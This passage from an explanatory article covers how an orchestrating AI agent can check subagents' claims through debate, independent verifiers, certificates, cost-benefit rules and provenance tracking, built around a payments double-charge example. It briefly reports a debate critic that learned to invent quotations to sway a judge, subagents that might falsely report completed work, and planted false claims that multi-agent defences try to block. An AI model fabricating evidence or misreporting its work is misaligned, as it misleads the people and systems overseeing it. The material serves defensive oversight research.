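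*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges answered questions about a text. Debate could beat "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer, when the judges could not read the text. The advantage shrank when they could read it, so part of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages.

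Quoted passages will help an orchestrator only if they are real. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to invent quotations, which easily swayed a weakened judge. In the payments case, the harness could compare every quoted log line with the log before the orchestrator reads the argument.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate helps when the judge can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Judges were scored on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged. It also helped one pair of Qwen models, but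 made no clear difference for two other pairs.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it. With only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain this pattern. Further rounds added no measurable benefit, which may be the most useful result for an orchestrator. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

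Judges don't always benefit from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about science or technology and another argue for a false one. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the eight AI judges tested without an implanted belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One debater in this study always had to defend a falsehood, whereas the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a correct solution. An orchestrator that orders a subagent to attack every report may get skilful objections to true claims.

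A less adversarial format may suit a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The agreement it produces can have the same weakness as any other consensus, so a strong orchestrator may learn more from seeing the disagreement.

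### Checking where the reasoning splits

An orchestrator can also use disagreement without asking the subagents to discuss it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that compares agents' reasoning at the points where it diverges.

The system divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. This produces a tree that branches where the agents start to differ. At each split, another model, the auditor, reads the steps that the agents share and the next few steps on each branch. It checks for problems such as arithmetic errors, faulty logic and unsupported assumptions, then picks the better-supported branch.

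Suppose all three subagents in the payments case agree that the card processor replied late. Two then assume that the first charge went through before the retry, while the third finds two queue entries for the same payment. The auditor would compare the evidence for those two steps rather than choose between three complete reports. It wouldn't count the agreement between the first two subagents as evidence for their assumption.

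Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. It was most useful when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. On school mathematics problems of this kind, it chose the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a model that judged the full solutions. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor overruled it 2.7% of the time. At those rates, it corrects more answers than it spoils as long as there is at least one problem where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right. It also used 45% fewer tokens than the model that judged the full solutions.

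The agents were again small models, and the gain over voting on school mathematics shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest of them. Yang and colleagues had also trained the auditor on examples where both right and wrong branches were available, so that it wouldn't rely on popularity. An untrained orchestrator may do worse. The method can't help if every agent makes the same mistake. It also needs the reasoning steps, which an ordinary subagent report leaves out, so the orchestrator would have to request the main steps and the evidence for each. Agents often settle on an answer before they write their reasons, so those steps may not show how a subagent reached its conclusion, but the orchestrator can still check whether they support it.

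### When to collect answers before any exchange

If an orchestrator plans to treat agreement as evidence, it should save every subagent's answer before any of them sees another's. This takes almost no extra work, since a standard debate starts with independent answers. The orchestrator can't get independent answers later, because a subagent that has read the other reports can't show what it would have concluded on its own.

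If the subagents' first answers agree, they have little to debate, and debating will mainly make them more certain. An orchestrator that still has doubts would do better to look for new evidence. If the answers differ and the decision matters, it can ask for evidence on the point of disagreement or for one critique of the leading diagnosis. It should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones so that, when the database subagent switches to blaming retries, the orchestrator can ask which log entry changed its answer. If no entry did, the switch shouldn't count as another vote for the retry diagnosis.

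Subagents need to exchange information early when each has only part of the evidence, as in the emergency task where no agent had information about both the river and the dam. But they can share facts without sharing conclusions. For example, the database subagent can report that some payments appear twice in the queue, then let the others interpret this before it shares its own diagnosis of the faulty component.

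## What does it prove when a second agent derives the claim again?

An orchestrator that still doubts a diagnosis can send another agent to verify it. "Verify" can mean four different jobs, which catch different mistakes:

- Rereading the report: the verifier sees only the text and judges whether it is clear, complete and consistent.
- Checking the attached evidence: the verifier opens the log entries or lines of code that the report cites and sees whether they support the claim.
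- Trying to refute the claim: the verifier knows the claim and searches the source material for anything that contradicts it.
- Independent re-derivation: the verifier gets the question and the source material but not the first answer. The orchestrator compares the two answers afterwards.

Rereading the retry diagnosis would do little to check it, because it would be clear and consistent even if it were false. In *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that scores how completely each report answers its question, so that the orchestrator can send subagents back to fill the gaps. On 25 market research questions, their system averaged 4.2 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for a single agent. They didn't measure accuracy, because such questions have no single right answer. Their verifier could easily pass a thorough report of a wrong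 diagnosis.

Checking the attached evidence can expose a quotation that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. *Phantom Merge* (2026) tested this on shopping agents that pick one product and describe another. A "cite-or-drop" verifier caught 79% of these mix-ups but also rejected 21% of the correct claims. A bigger problem is that the subagent chose the evidence. If the retry subagent attaches three double charges that each followed a retry, a verifier that opens only those three entries will find nothing wrong.

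### Anthropic's second wave

Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* includes working code for a system that combines refutation with re-derivation:

1. Each subagent finishes by filling in a structured report. Every finding needs a one-sentence claim, the evidence for it (a file, line or command output) and a severity.
2. The harness starts a verifier for each report. The verifier must try to refute the report, work out the claims again from the source, and answer "refuted" if uncertain. It must also cite the line or output that decided the matter.
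3. The orchestrator receives both the original report and the verdict.

The verifier has the same command-line tool as the subagent, so it can open files the subagent's report left out. Both reports go back to the orchestrator, so it can see and weigh any disagreement.

However, this isn't strictly independent re-derivation, because the verifier's prompt contains the whole first report and the verifier runs on the same model. Running the same verification again adds no evidence, because the code saves each verdict under its exact prompt and returns the saved one.

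Answering "refuted" when uncertain is cautious, but it gives the orchestrator the same answer for uncertainty as for evidence against the claim. Suppose a verifier confirms 75% of true claims, is uncertain about 20% and finds evidence against 5%. For false claims, the figures are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the orchestrator is initially 66% confident in a claim, evidence against it should lower that confidence to 16%, while uncertainty should lower it only to 49%. If the orchestrator learns only that the answer was "refuted", its confidence should fall to 35%. Anthropic's verifier also has to give a reason, which should often reveal whether it found evidence against the claim or was just uncertain.

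### What a confirmation is worth

After the first report on the payments fault, the orchestrator gave the retry diagnosis a probability of 66%, or odds of 1.93. Suppose a verifier confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the probability to about 95%.

But the 10% must measure how often the verifier confirms false claims that have already fooled the first subagent, which are likely to be harder to detect than false claims in general. Suppose both agents assume that any charge soon after a retry must come from that retry. The verifier might then confirm 60% of these false claims. Its confirmation would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the probability to 74%, however many lines of code it cites.

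*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this benefit as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that were right before checking. In the payments example, the gain is 29 percentage points for the first verifier and 8 for the one that shares the misconception.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

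Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs.

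Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight versions failed at once.

The students had worked separately, but some had the same misconceptions. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and the problem itself seems to have led students to the same mistakes.

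But their counts also contain good news for re-derivation. When one version failed on an input, another version chosen at random failed on it too only 1.8% of the time. That is about 36 times the rate for independent failures, yet a second program would still have exposed nearly every failure. (One poor program accounts for half of all the failures. Without it, the figure could be as high as 3.9%.)

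Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Cost was long a major obstacle to the method, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

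### Does hiding the first answer help?

A wrong answer can mislead a verifier even when the verifier knows it may be wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models problems with an incorrect draft solution and told them to verify the draft before solving the problem. On 21 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 58.6% without a draft to 20.5% with one. GPT-5's fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%. Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, most of the open-weight models did worse on most tasks than they did without a draft. Hiding the first answer is therefore most important when the verifier is a weaker model.

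An older experiment shows the benefit of hiding the first answer from the checker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in New York. The model then wrote questions to check its list, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, and answered them. In its first lists, 17% of the names were right. The share rose to 29% when the model could see its list while answering the questions, and to 36% when it couldn't.

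The checking also removed correct names. With the list hidden, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The model had no documents to consult, so it could check its answers only against its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later version that answers the questions from documents and flags unverifiable claims for the user.

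Hiding the answer doesn't help if the verifier simply makes the same mistake again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images, with each model checking its own answers in a fresh context. The last two columns follow from the paper's averages:

| How the verifier checks | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
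|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer directly | 72.9% | 16.1% | 1.15 |
| Solves the problem again with the answer hidden | 89.6% | 5.2% | 1.06 |
| Describes the image first, then judges the answer | 58.9% | 25.5% | 1.26 |
| Tests a specific difference between two answers | 39.5% | 38.0% | 1.57 |

Solving the problem again was the least informative check. When the first answer was wrong, the model gave the same or a compatible answer again 79.0% of the time. The verifiers also made little use of the images. When the researchers replaced an image with a similar one, 66.4% of the mistaken acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones stayed the same.

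The last method in the table, MirageCheck, uses the second answer to find something to test. The model solves the problem again without seeing the first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. A fresh instance answers that question from the image alone, and the model decides which of the two answers the observation supports. In the payments case, if the second answer identifies the queue as the cause, the neutral question could be how many queue entries each double-charged payment has. An agent could count them without knowing either diagnosis.

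MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 38% of the right ones. With verifiers this weak, an acceptance would raise belief in the retry diagnosis only from 66% to 75%.

Stronger models do better, especially if they decide what to look for before they see the work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models judge about 1,300 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites and computers. In the two-step method, the verifier described what success should involve after seeing only the task and the first screenshot, then judged the full record of screenshots and actions. With GPT-5 as the verifier, this cut the share of failures it missed from 22% to 13%, but raised the share of successes it wrongly rejected from 14% to 15%. A confirmation from GPT-5 would then multiply the odds that the agent had succeeded by 6.5 instead of 3.9.

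An orchestrator can copy this by asking a verifier what it would expect to find in the logs if retries cause the double charges, before giving it the first subagent's report. The verifier can still examine the first subagent's evidence, but it will judge that evidence by a standard it set before seeing it.

### Fresh contexts and different models

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A reviewer in a fresh session, with only the finished work, found 27.1% of the errors, and 31.5% of the problems it reported matched a planted error. A reviewer with the full history of how the work was produced found 28.3% of the errors, and 26.2% of the problems it reported matched. Some of the other reported problems may have been real, unplanted errors.

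Song first reported that the fresh session was better, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unreliable records. Song still found that a fresh session beat a second review in the original session, which found 22.7% of the errors and was right less often. Every approach missed more than 70% of the errors Song had planted.

A fresh context removes the earlier conversation but leaves the model's habits of reasoning. *QED* (2026), a paper on a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that a model checking its own proofs in separate calls still often missed subtle flaws. Jin and colleagues measured a similar effect by having their six models judge one another's wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it.

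Using a different model usually helps. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found larger gains from verification when the verifier came from a different model family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Models trained to reason gained least from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem.

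Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. A verifier will probably be more useful to an orchestrator for checking whether two timestamps are in the right order than for checking how a particular card processor behaves.

*AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) found the opposite pattern when models labelled tutors' actions in teaching sessions. Models were consistently more reliable when they checked their own labels, while checks by a different model helped in some pairings and did harm in others. Such labels depend on how a model interprets the instructions, so a second model may introduce a new interpretation instead of correcting a mistake.

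### When the verifier is wrong to object

A verifier can reject many claims and still be unreliable. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions and GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against medical guidelines. They then audited all 606 claims the verifier rejected. Only 44.7% to 50.6% were real errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Most of the other rejections were the verifier's mistakes.

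Accepted claims were much safer. Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of them were wrong, based on an expert's blind review of 100. The whole procedure cut genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but 35% of the remaining errors came from the corrections. If the orchestrator had rewritten its diagnosis after every objection, it would have replaced some true claims with false ones.

An orchestrator therefore needs to know both of a verifier's error rates. The verdicts of one verifier in *Trust but Verify* (2026) added little, because 97.3% of the answers it accepted were right, but so were 90.7% of the answers it did not accept.

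One remedy is to treat an objection as a claim that also needs checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has one component propose possible errors and another decide whether each is real and serious. In the payments case, one agent might suggest that the two logs use different time zones. Another could check this by looking up the zones, which is much easier than judging the whole diagnosis.

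*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a claim may survive an attempt to refute it only because the verifier didn't try the right attack or shares the first agent's error. The orchestrator should therefore ask what the verifier looked at. "I found no double charges without a retry" is much stronger evidence if the verifier searched the whole month than if it searched ten entries.

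### Evidence that needs no trust in its author

Some evidence is convincing no matter who supplies it. A Sudoku solution may take hours to find, but anyone can check its rows, columns and boxes in a minute. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, apply a more general version of this idea to agents. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by following an agreed procedure, which must have two properties:

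- Completeness: if the statement is true, a capable prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with a small probability.

Soundness is valuable to an orchestrator because it holds even if the subagent is careless or dishonest.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks which network it was. If the networks really have the same structure, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. An orchestrator could similarly test a subagent's claim that two versions of the retry code behave differently. The harness would run one version at random and ask the subagent which one produced the output.

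Even strong models often fail to produce such evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 of Shu and colleagues' 100 test cases. It passed 16 of the 24 that used existing tools, including Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, and Dafny, which checks programs. A subagent's failure to prove a claim is therefore only weak evidence that the claim is false.

For the payments fault, the most practical evidence is a reproducible test. The retry subagent could supply a script that makes a test payment, delays the card processor's reply and counts the charges. If the harness runs the script itself, the orchestrator doesn't have to believe the subagent's account, and the test would immediately expose a false report of completed work.

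But the test would show only that the retry code can charge a customer twice, not that it charged these customers twice. Someone also has to read the script, since a careless subagent could write one that creates the second charge without going through the retry code. *Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly distinguishes confirming that a repeated calculation gives the same result from showing that the result is correct.

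A computer-checked proof has similar limits. Suppose a subagent proves that the retry code never charges the same payment number twice. The proof settles that statement, given its assumptions. But if the database upgrade put one purchase in the queue under two payment numbers, the customer would still pay twice. The orchestrator has to judge whether the formal statement captures what matters and whether the live system meets the assumptions.

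Mechanical checks can also reject good work for trivial reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrongful rejections were caused by differences in language, formatting or notation. When a subagent's test fails, the orchestrator should check why before it drops the claim.

### When is a check worth its cost?

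Suppose that without a check, the orchestrator would accept a claim and act on it. Whether to check first depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the claim is true.
- *d* is the probability that the check rejects the claim if it is false.
- *f* is the probability that the check rejects the claim if it is true.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a false claim.
- *M* is the loss from discarding a true claim.
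- *C* is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, the orchestrator pays *C*, still acts on the false claims that the check misses, and discards the true claims that it wrongly rejects. The expected loss is then

*C* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *pfM*.

The check pays if this is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *C* + *pfM*.

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the resources it uses plus the harm it does by rejecting true claims.

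Suppose switching off retries because of a false diagnosis would cost $6,000 in failed payments and more double charges. Discarding a true diagnosis would cost $4,000, because the double charges would continue while people looked for another cause. A verifier costs $100, rejects 90% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. If *p*, the probability that the diagnosis is true, is 0.66, the check prevents an expected 0.34 × 0.9 × $6,000, or $1,836, of harm. Its expected cost is $100 + 0.66 × 0.1 × $4,000, or $364, so it is well worth running. Even the verifier that shares the first subagent's misconception, and so rejects only 40% of false claims, prevents an expected $816 of harm.

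If the better verifier confirms the diagnosis, *p* rises to 0.95. A second check of the same quality would then prevent $270 of expected harm but cost $480, so the orchestrator should stop checking and act.

The rule also shows when a check is pointless even if it is free. With *C* at zero, it becomes

*pf* / ((1 − *p*)*d*) < *L*/*M*.

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the check has rejected it. If those odds are still high enough to justify acting, the verdict can't change the decision. For example, if the diagnosis starts with a 95% probability of being true, a rejection from the verifier that shares the misconception would lower that to 83%. With these losses, the orchestrator should still act on the diagnosis, so it has no reason to request the check.

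The rule compares checking only with acting unchecked, which can be misleading when the stakes are high. Suppose *L* is $20,000. Acting unchecked would then lose $6,800 on average, while dropping the diagnosis and leaving retries on would lose $2,640. Following the better verifier would lose only $1,044, but following the one with the shared misconception would lose $4,444, which is worse than leaving retries on. When an action is risky, a weak check can be worse than doing nothing because the orchestrator may act on a wrong claim that passes the check.

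These numbers are rough in practice. The orchestrator can estimate *d* and *f* from old faults with known causes, just as it would estimate a subagent's accuracy, but the sample should include some false diagnoses that fooled an earlier subagent. Often the orchestrator only needs to know whether one side of the inequality is much larger than the other.

### When no check is possible

Sometimes the queue has emptied, the logs have expired, or only one subagent could see the evidence. The orchestrator still has to decide what to say and do.

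The orchestrator can hedge by reporting exactly what evidence is missing. "The retry code can charge a customer twice, but nobody has matched a double charge to a retry" is much more informative to the engineer than "the retry code is probably at fault". The orchestrator should use the same wording in any task message that mentions the diagnosis, so that other subagents don't take it as settled.

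The orchestrator can also choose an action that does little harm if the claim is false. This lowers *L*, so the orchestrator can act on weaker evidence. For example, it could switch off retries for 1% of customers for an hour and compare them with everyone else. This change is easy to undo and produces new evidence. It could also block a second charge for the same order, which would stop the double charges whether the retry code or the queue is responsible.

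Other actions are hard to take back, such as telling thousands of customers what went wrong. If the claim behind such an action is still in doubt, the orchestrator should ask a person. The question should include the diagnosis, the evidence for it, what nobody could check and what will happen if the diagnosis is wrong. Asking only "Shall I switch off retries?" would hide the doubt. An engineer who knows these details may remember something that no subagent saw, such as that the double charges began after the database upgrade.

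## How can a system avoid reusing unchecked claims as facts?

A careful report can turn into an unfounded claim even if no agent makes a new mistake about the payments. It only has to get shorter each time an agent passes it on:

1. The retry subagent reports: "The retry code can charge a customer twice, but I have not matched a double charge to a retry."
2. The orchestrator summarizes: "The retry code probably causes the double charges."
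3. A note in shared memory, which all the agents can read, says: "Cause of double charges: retry code."
4. The next task message says: "Fix the retry bug that is double-charging customers."

The subagent that receives the last message has no sign that anyone was ever unsure.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured this kind of loss by passing a news article through chains of 100 model calls, where each call had to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived. The city's name always survived, but hedges, such as a budget being "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. The article contained only two hedges, so the exact rate could differ for other texts.

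Repeated relaying can make tentative and confident texts sound about equally certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, but after 100 steps they were all close to 4.4. After such relaying, an orchestrator can't tell from a report's tone whether it began as a guess or a test result.

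Memory software can remove a hedge in a single step. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Both rewrote a casual remark about Alice's promotion as a flat statement that she had administrator access, no matter how Kwon phrased the remark. A store that kept the original sentences preserved the hedge.

### The same chain with provenance records

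A provenance record keeps the qualifier in a separate field, so a shorter summary doesn't remove it. For the payments fault, the records might look like this:

| | Claim | Source | Evidence | Status | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The retry code can charge a customer twice | Retry subagent | Lines of code and a test that the harness ran | Confirmed | B |
| B | Retries caused the reported double charges | Retry subagent | Inferred from A, with no matching log entry | Unchecked | C and D |
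| C | The new retry code will stop the double charges | Subagent that wrote the fix | Assumes B | Unchecked | Release of the fix |
| D | Customers should hear that retries were the cause | Subagent that wrote the notice | Assumes B | Unchecked | Notice to customers |

The orchestrator can now see that the fix and the notice both depend on one unchecked inference, and that neither independently confirms the diagnosis, because both took it from B.

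Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether records like these stop claims from changing. They passed claims that lacked enough evidence through chains of five small models, using either the same model five times or five different models. With plain text, 62.7% of claims kept their original meaning in the same-model chains and 31.3% did in the mixed chains. When each claim travelled with its status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose to 97.0% and 95.7%.

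The format may explain much of this improvement, because returning the claim in a labelled field may have encouraged the agents with records to copy it. The records also preserved unsupported claims without checking or stopping them. The models couldn't always maintain the records, and Mistral 7B returned a complete one only 64.6% of the time in the mixed chain. It is safer for the harness to store the record and attach it to each message.

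*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a harness that also rejects a claim if the agent tries to fill in the protected fields. It ignores the agent's stated confidence and weights the claim by the kind of evidence, such as 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for tool output and 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion. Claim B would start at no more than 0.30, however sure the retry subagent sounded. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that limits trust in content from mixed sources to the level of the weaker source. A similar rule would stop B from gaining A's status just by citing A.

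### A layer that screens every message

Xie and colleagues, who modelled the spread of a false claim, also built software that acts on such records. They call it a governance layer. It handles every message between agents as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. It marks the claim as supported if it follows from them, contradicted if it conflicts with them, and unresolved otherwise.
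3. If any claim is contradicted, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.
4. A policy decides which unresolved claims to check. A check combines a search for outside evidence with a language model's judgement, and it can confirm the claim, reject it or leave it unresolved.
5. The layer passes on supported claims and records them as confirmed. It passes on unresolved claims with a tag and keeps them out of the confirmed set.

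After a limited number of rewrites, the layer drops any claims that are still contradicted and lets the rest through, so the work doesn't stall.

Of the three policies, Speed checks no unresolved claims, Strict checks all of them, and Balanced checks only those from influential agents, such as those that summarize or make decisions. In the payments case, Balanced would let the retry subagent's diagnosis through with a tag, then check it when the orchestrator repeated it in a task message. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, because the orchestrator's messages reach every other subagent.

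### What the evaluation found

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in messages in three frameworks. Some claims were plain statements, while others were presented as company policy or urgent security advice. They compared the layer with three other defences:

- Self-reflection: each agent reviews its own message before sending it.
- AGrail: a monitor replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder.
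- Control-flow guard: software checks whether one agent is allowed to hand work to another.

| Defence | Runs that kept the false claim out of the final product | Runs that also produced a usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
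| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's main result is that the layer prevented final adoption of the false claim in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for Speed, the policy with the fewest checks, and results varied a lot between test conditions. When the claim was presented as company policy in the LangGraph framework, Speed kept it out in only 58.3% of runs, and Strict in 85.0%. When it was presented as security advice in the same framework, the extra checks made no difference, and all three policies kept it out in 76.7% of runs.

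The averages also include plain claims, which rarely got through in most settings even without a defence. If only the more persuasive claims are counted, the averages are 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict, compared with 6% for self-reflection. The layer was therefore most useful against the claims that agents were least able to resist on their own.

Moving from Speed to Balanced raised the average by four points and used 45% more tokens, while moving on to Strict added one more point and used 87% more tokens than Balanced. Whether the checks were worthwhile depended on the task. On data analysis, Balanced raised the share of clean results from 83.1% to 97.5%, but on general-knowledge questions Speed did best of the three. In a separate test, teams with no defence used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run, so even Speed may use roughly three times as much.

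Speed never looks anything up, so its success must come from tags or from blocking claims that contradict confirmed ones. Blocking seems to matter most. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step but left the checks in place, only 3.1% of runs kept the false claim out, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That is a problem in the payments case, where no confirmed claim contradicts the retry diagnosis yet. Strict might not help either, since its checks relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built, and nobody has one that contains the cause of a new fault.

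The paper doesn't report how many correct claims the layer blocked, but it gives indirect evidence. Nearly all the clean results were also usable, so the layer seldom ruined the task. AGrail often did, which is why its 79% falls to 11%. Xie and colleagues also tested the small comparison model on claims that people had labelled. It wrongly marked only 2.3% of the unsupported claims as supported, but its overall accuracy was 71.2%, and the reported percentages imply that it recognized about half of the supported claims. A correct claim that it misses may be checked unnecessarily, given a tag it doesn't deserve, or sent back to its sender for a rewrite.

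### Do agents take notice of a tag?

Tagging an unresolved claim helps only if the agent that reads the tag takes it into account. Kwon tested this with agents that decided whether to grant people access to a system. Their only evidence was a stored note that falsely said the person had high clearance. Without a label on the note, the agents wrongly granted 77% of requests. When the note was labeled as unverified, the rate fell to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 71% for Llama 3.1 70B. It didn't change for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B.

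The wording of the claim itself often had more effect. When the claim said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted requests wrongly, and the other three did so at most half as often as before. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" the same as a statement of fact. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, took nearly all the hedges into account, so current frontier models may handle them better.

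Kwon also tried telling the agents not to trust the note. This stopped the wrong grants, but the agents then referred every request to someone else, even when the note was correct. Two other remedies preserved the agents' ability to decide:

- Keeping the speaker's hedges when storing a remark cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on well-founded facts.
- Adding a second source, a staff directory, eliminated both wrong grants and unnecessary referrals for the three models tested. The directory was always right, so a less reliable source would help less.

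Stating the missing evidence in the claim is likely to work better than adding "unverified" after a confident sentence. Formally worded caveats may also be more likely to remain in summaries. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening video transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges.

### Withdrawing a claim and everything that rests on it

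Suppose the database subagent now finds double charges with no retry near them. The orchestrator withdraws claim B, but the fix and the customer notice still depend on it. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name "truth maintenance", which means storing the reasons for each belief and withdrawing the belief when those reasons fail.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that verify software and other items before publishing them. One item can depend on another, so revoking a signing key also invalidates everything signed with it, although the announcement names only the key. Agents that remembered verification results as separate facts published 62% of the items invalidated in this indirect way, although each stored result had been true when the agent recorded it.

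Their system, Tether, also records what each result depends on. Before showing the agent a stored pass, Tether follows those links. If anything the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent can check it again. With Tether, agents published 0.3% of the indirectly invalid items and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

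These results depend on complete links. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the verification, agents with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the invalid items. They published 1 of 370 when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. An orchestrator should therefore record a dependency as soon as it uses a claim. The connection between a request for a fix and B is in its context when it writes the task message, but may no longer be there when someone disproves B.

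When a system withdraws a claim, the claims that depend on it may still be true. The new retry code might still prevent a real fault, so "unsettled" is a better status for claim C than "false". Some conclusions also have several reasons, any one of which is enough. Blocking a second charge for the same order makes sense whether the retry code or the queue is at fault, but Tether would withdraw a conclusion if any of its recorded supports failed. One version of truth maintenance avoids this problem by recording the sets of assumptions that each belief rests on. *MemShift* (2026) traces this approach to work by Johan de Kleer in 1986.

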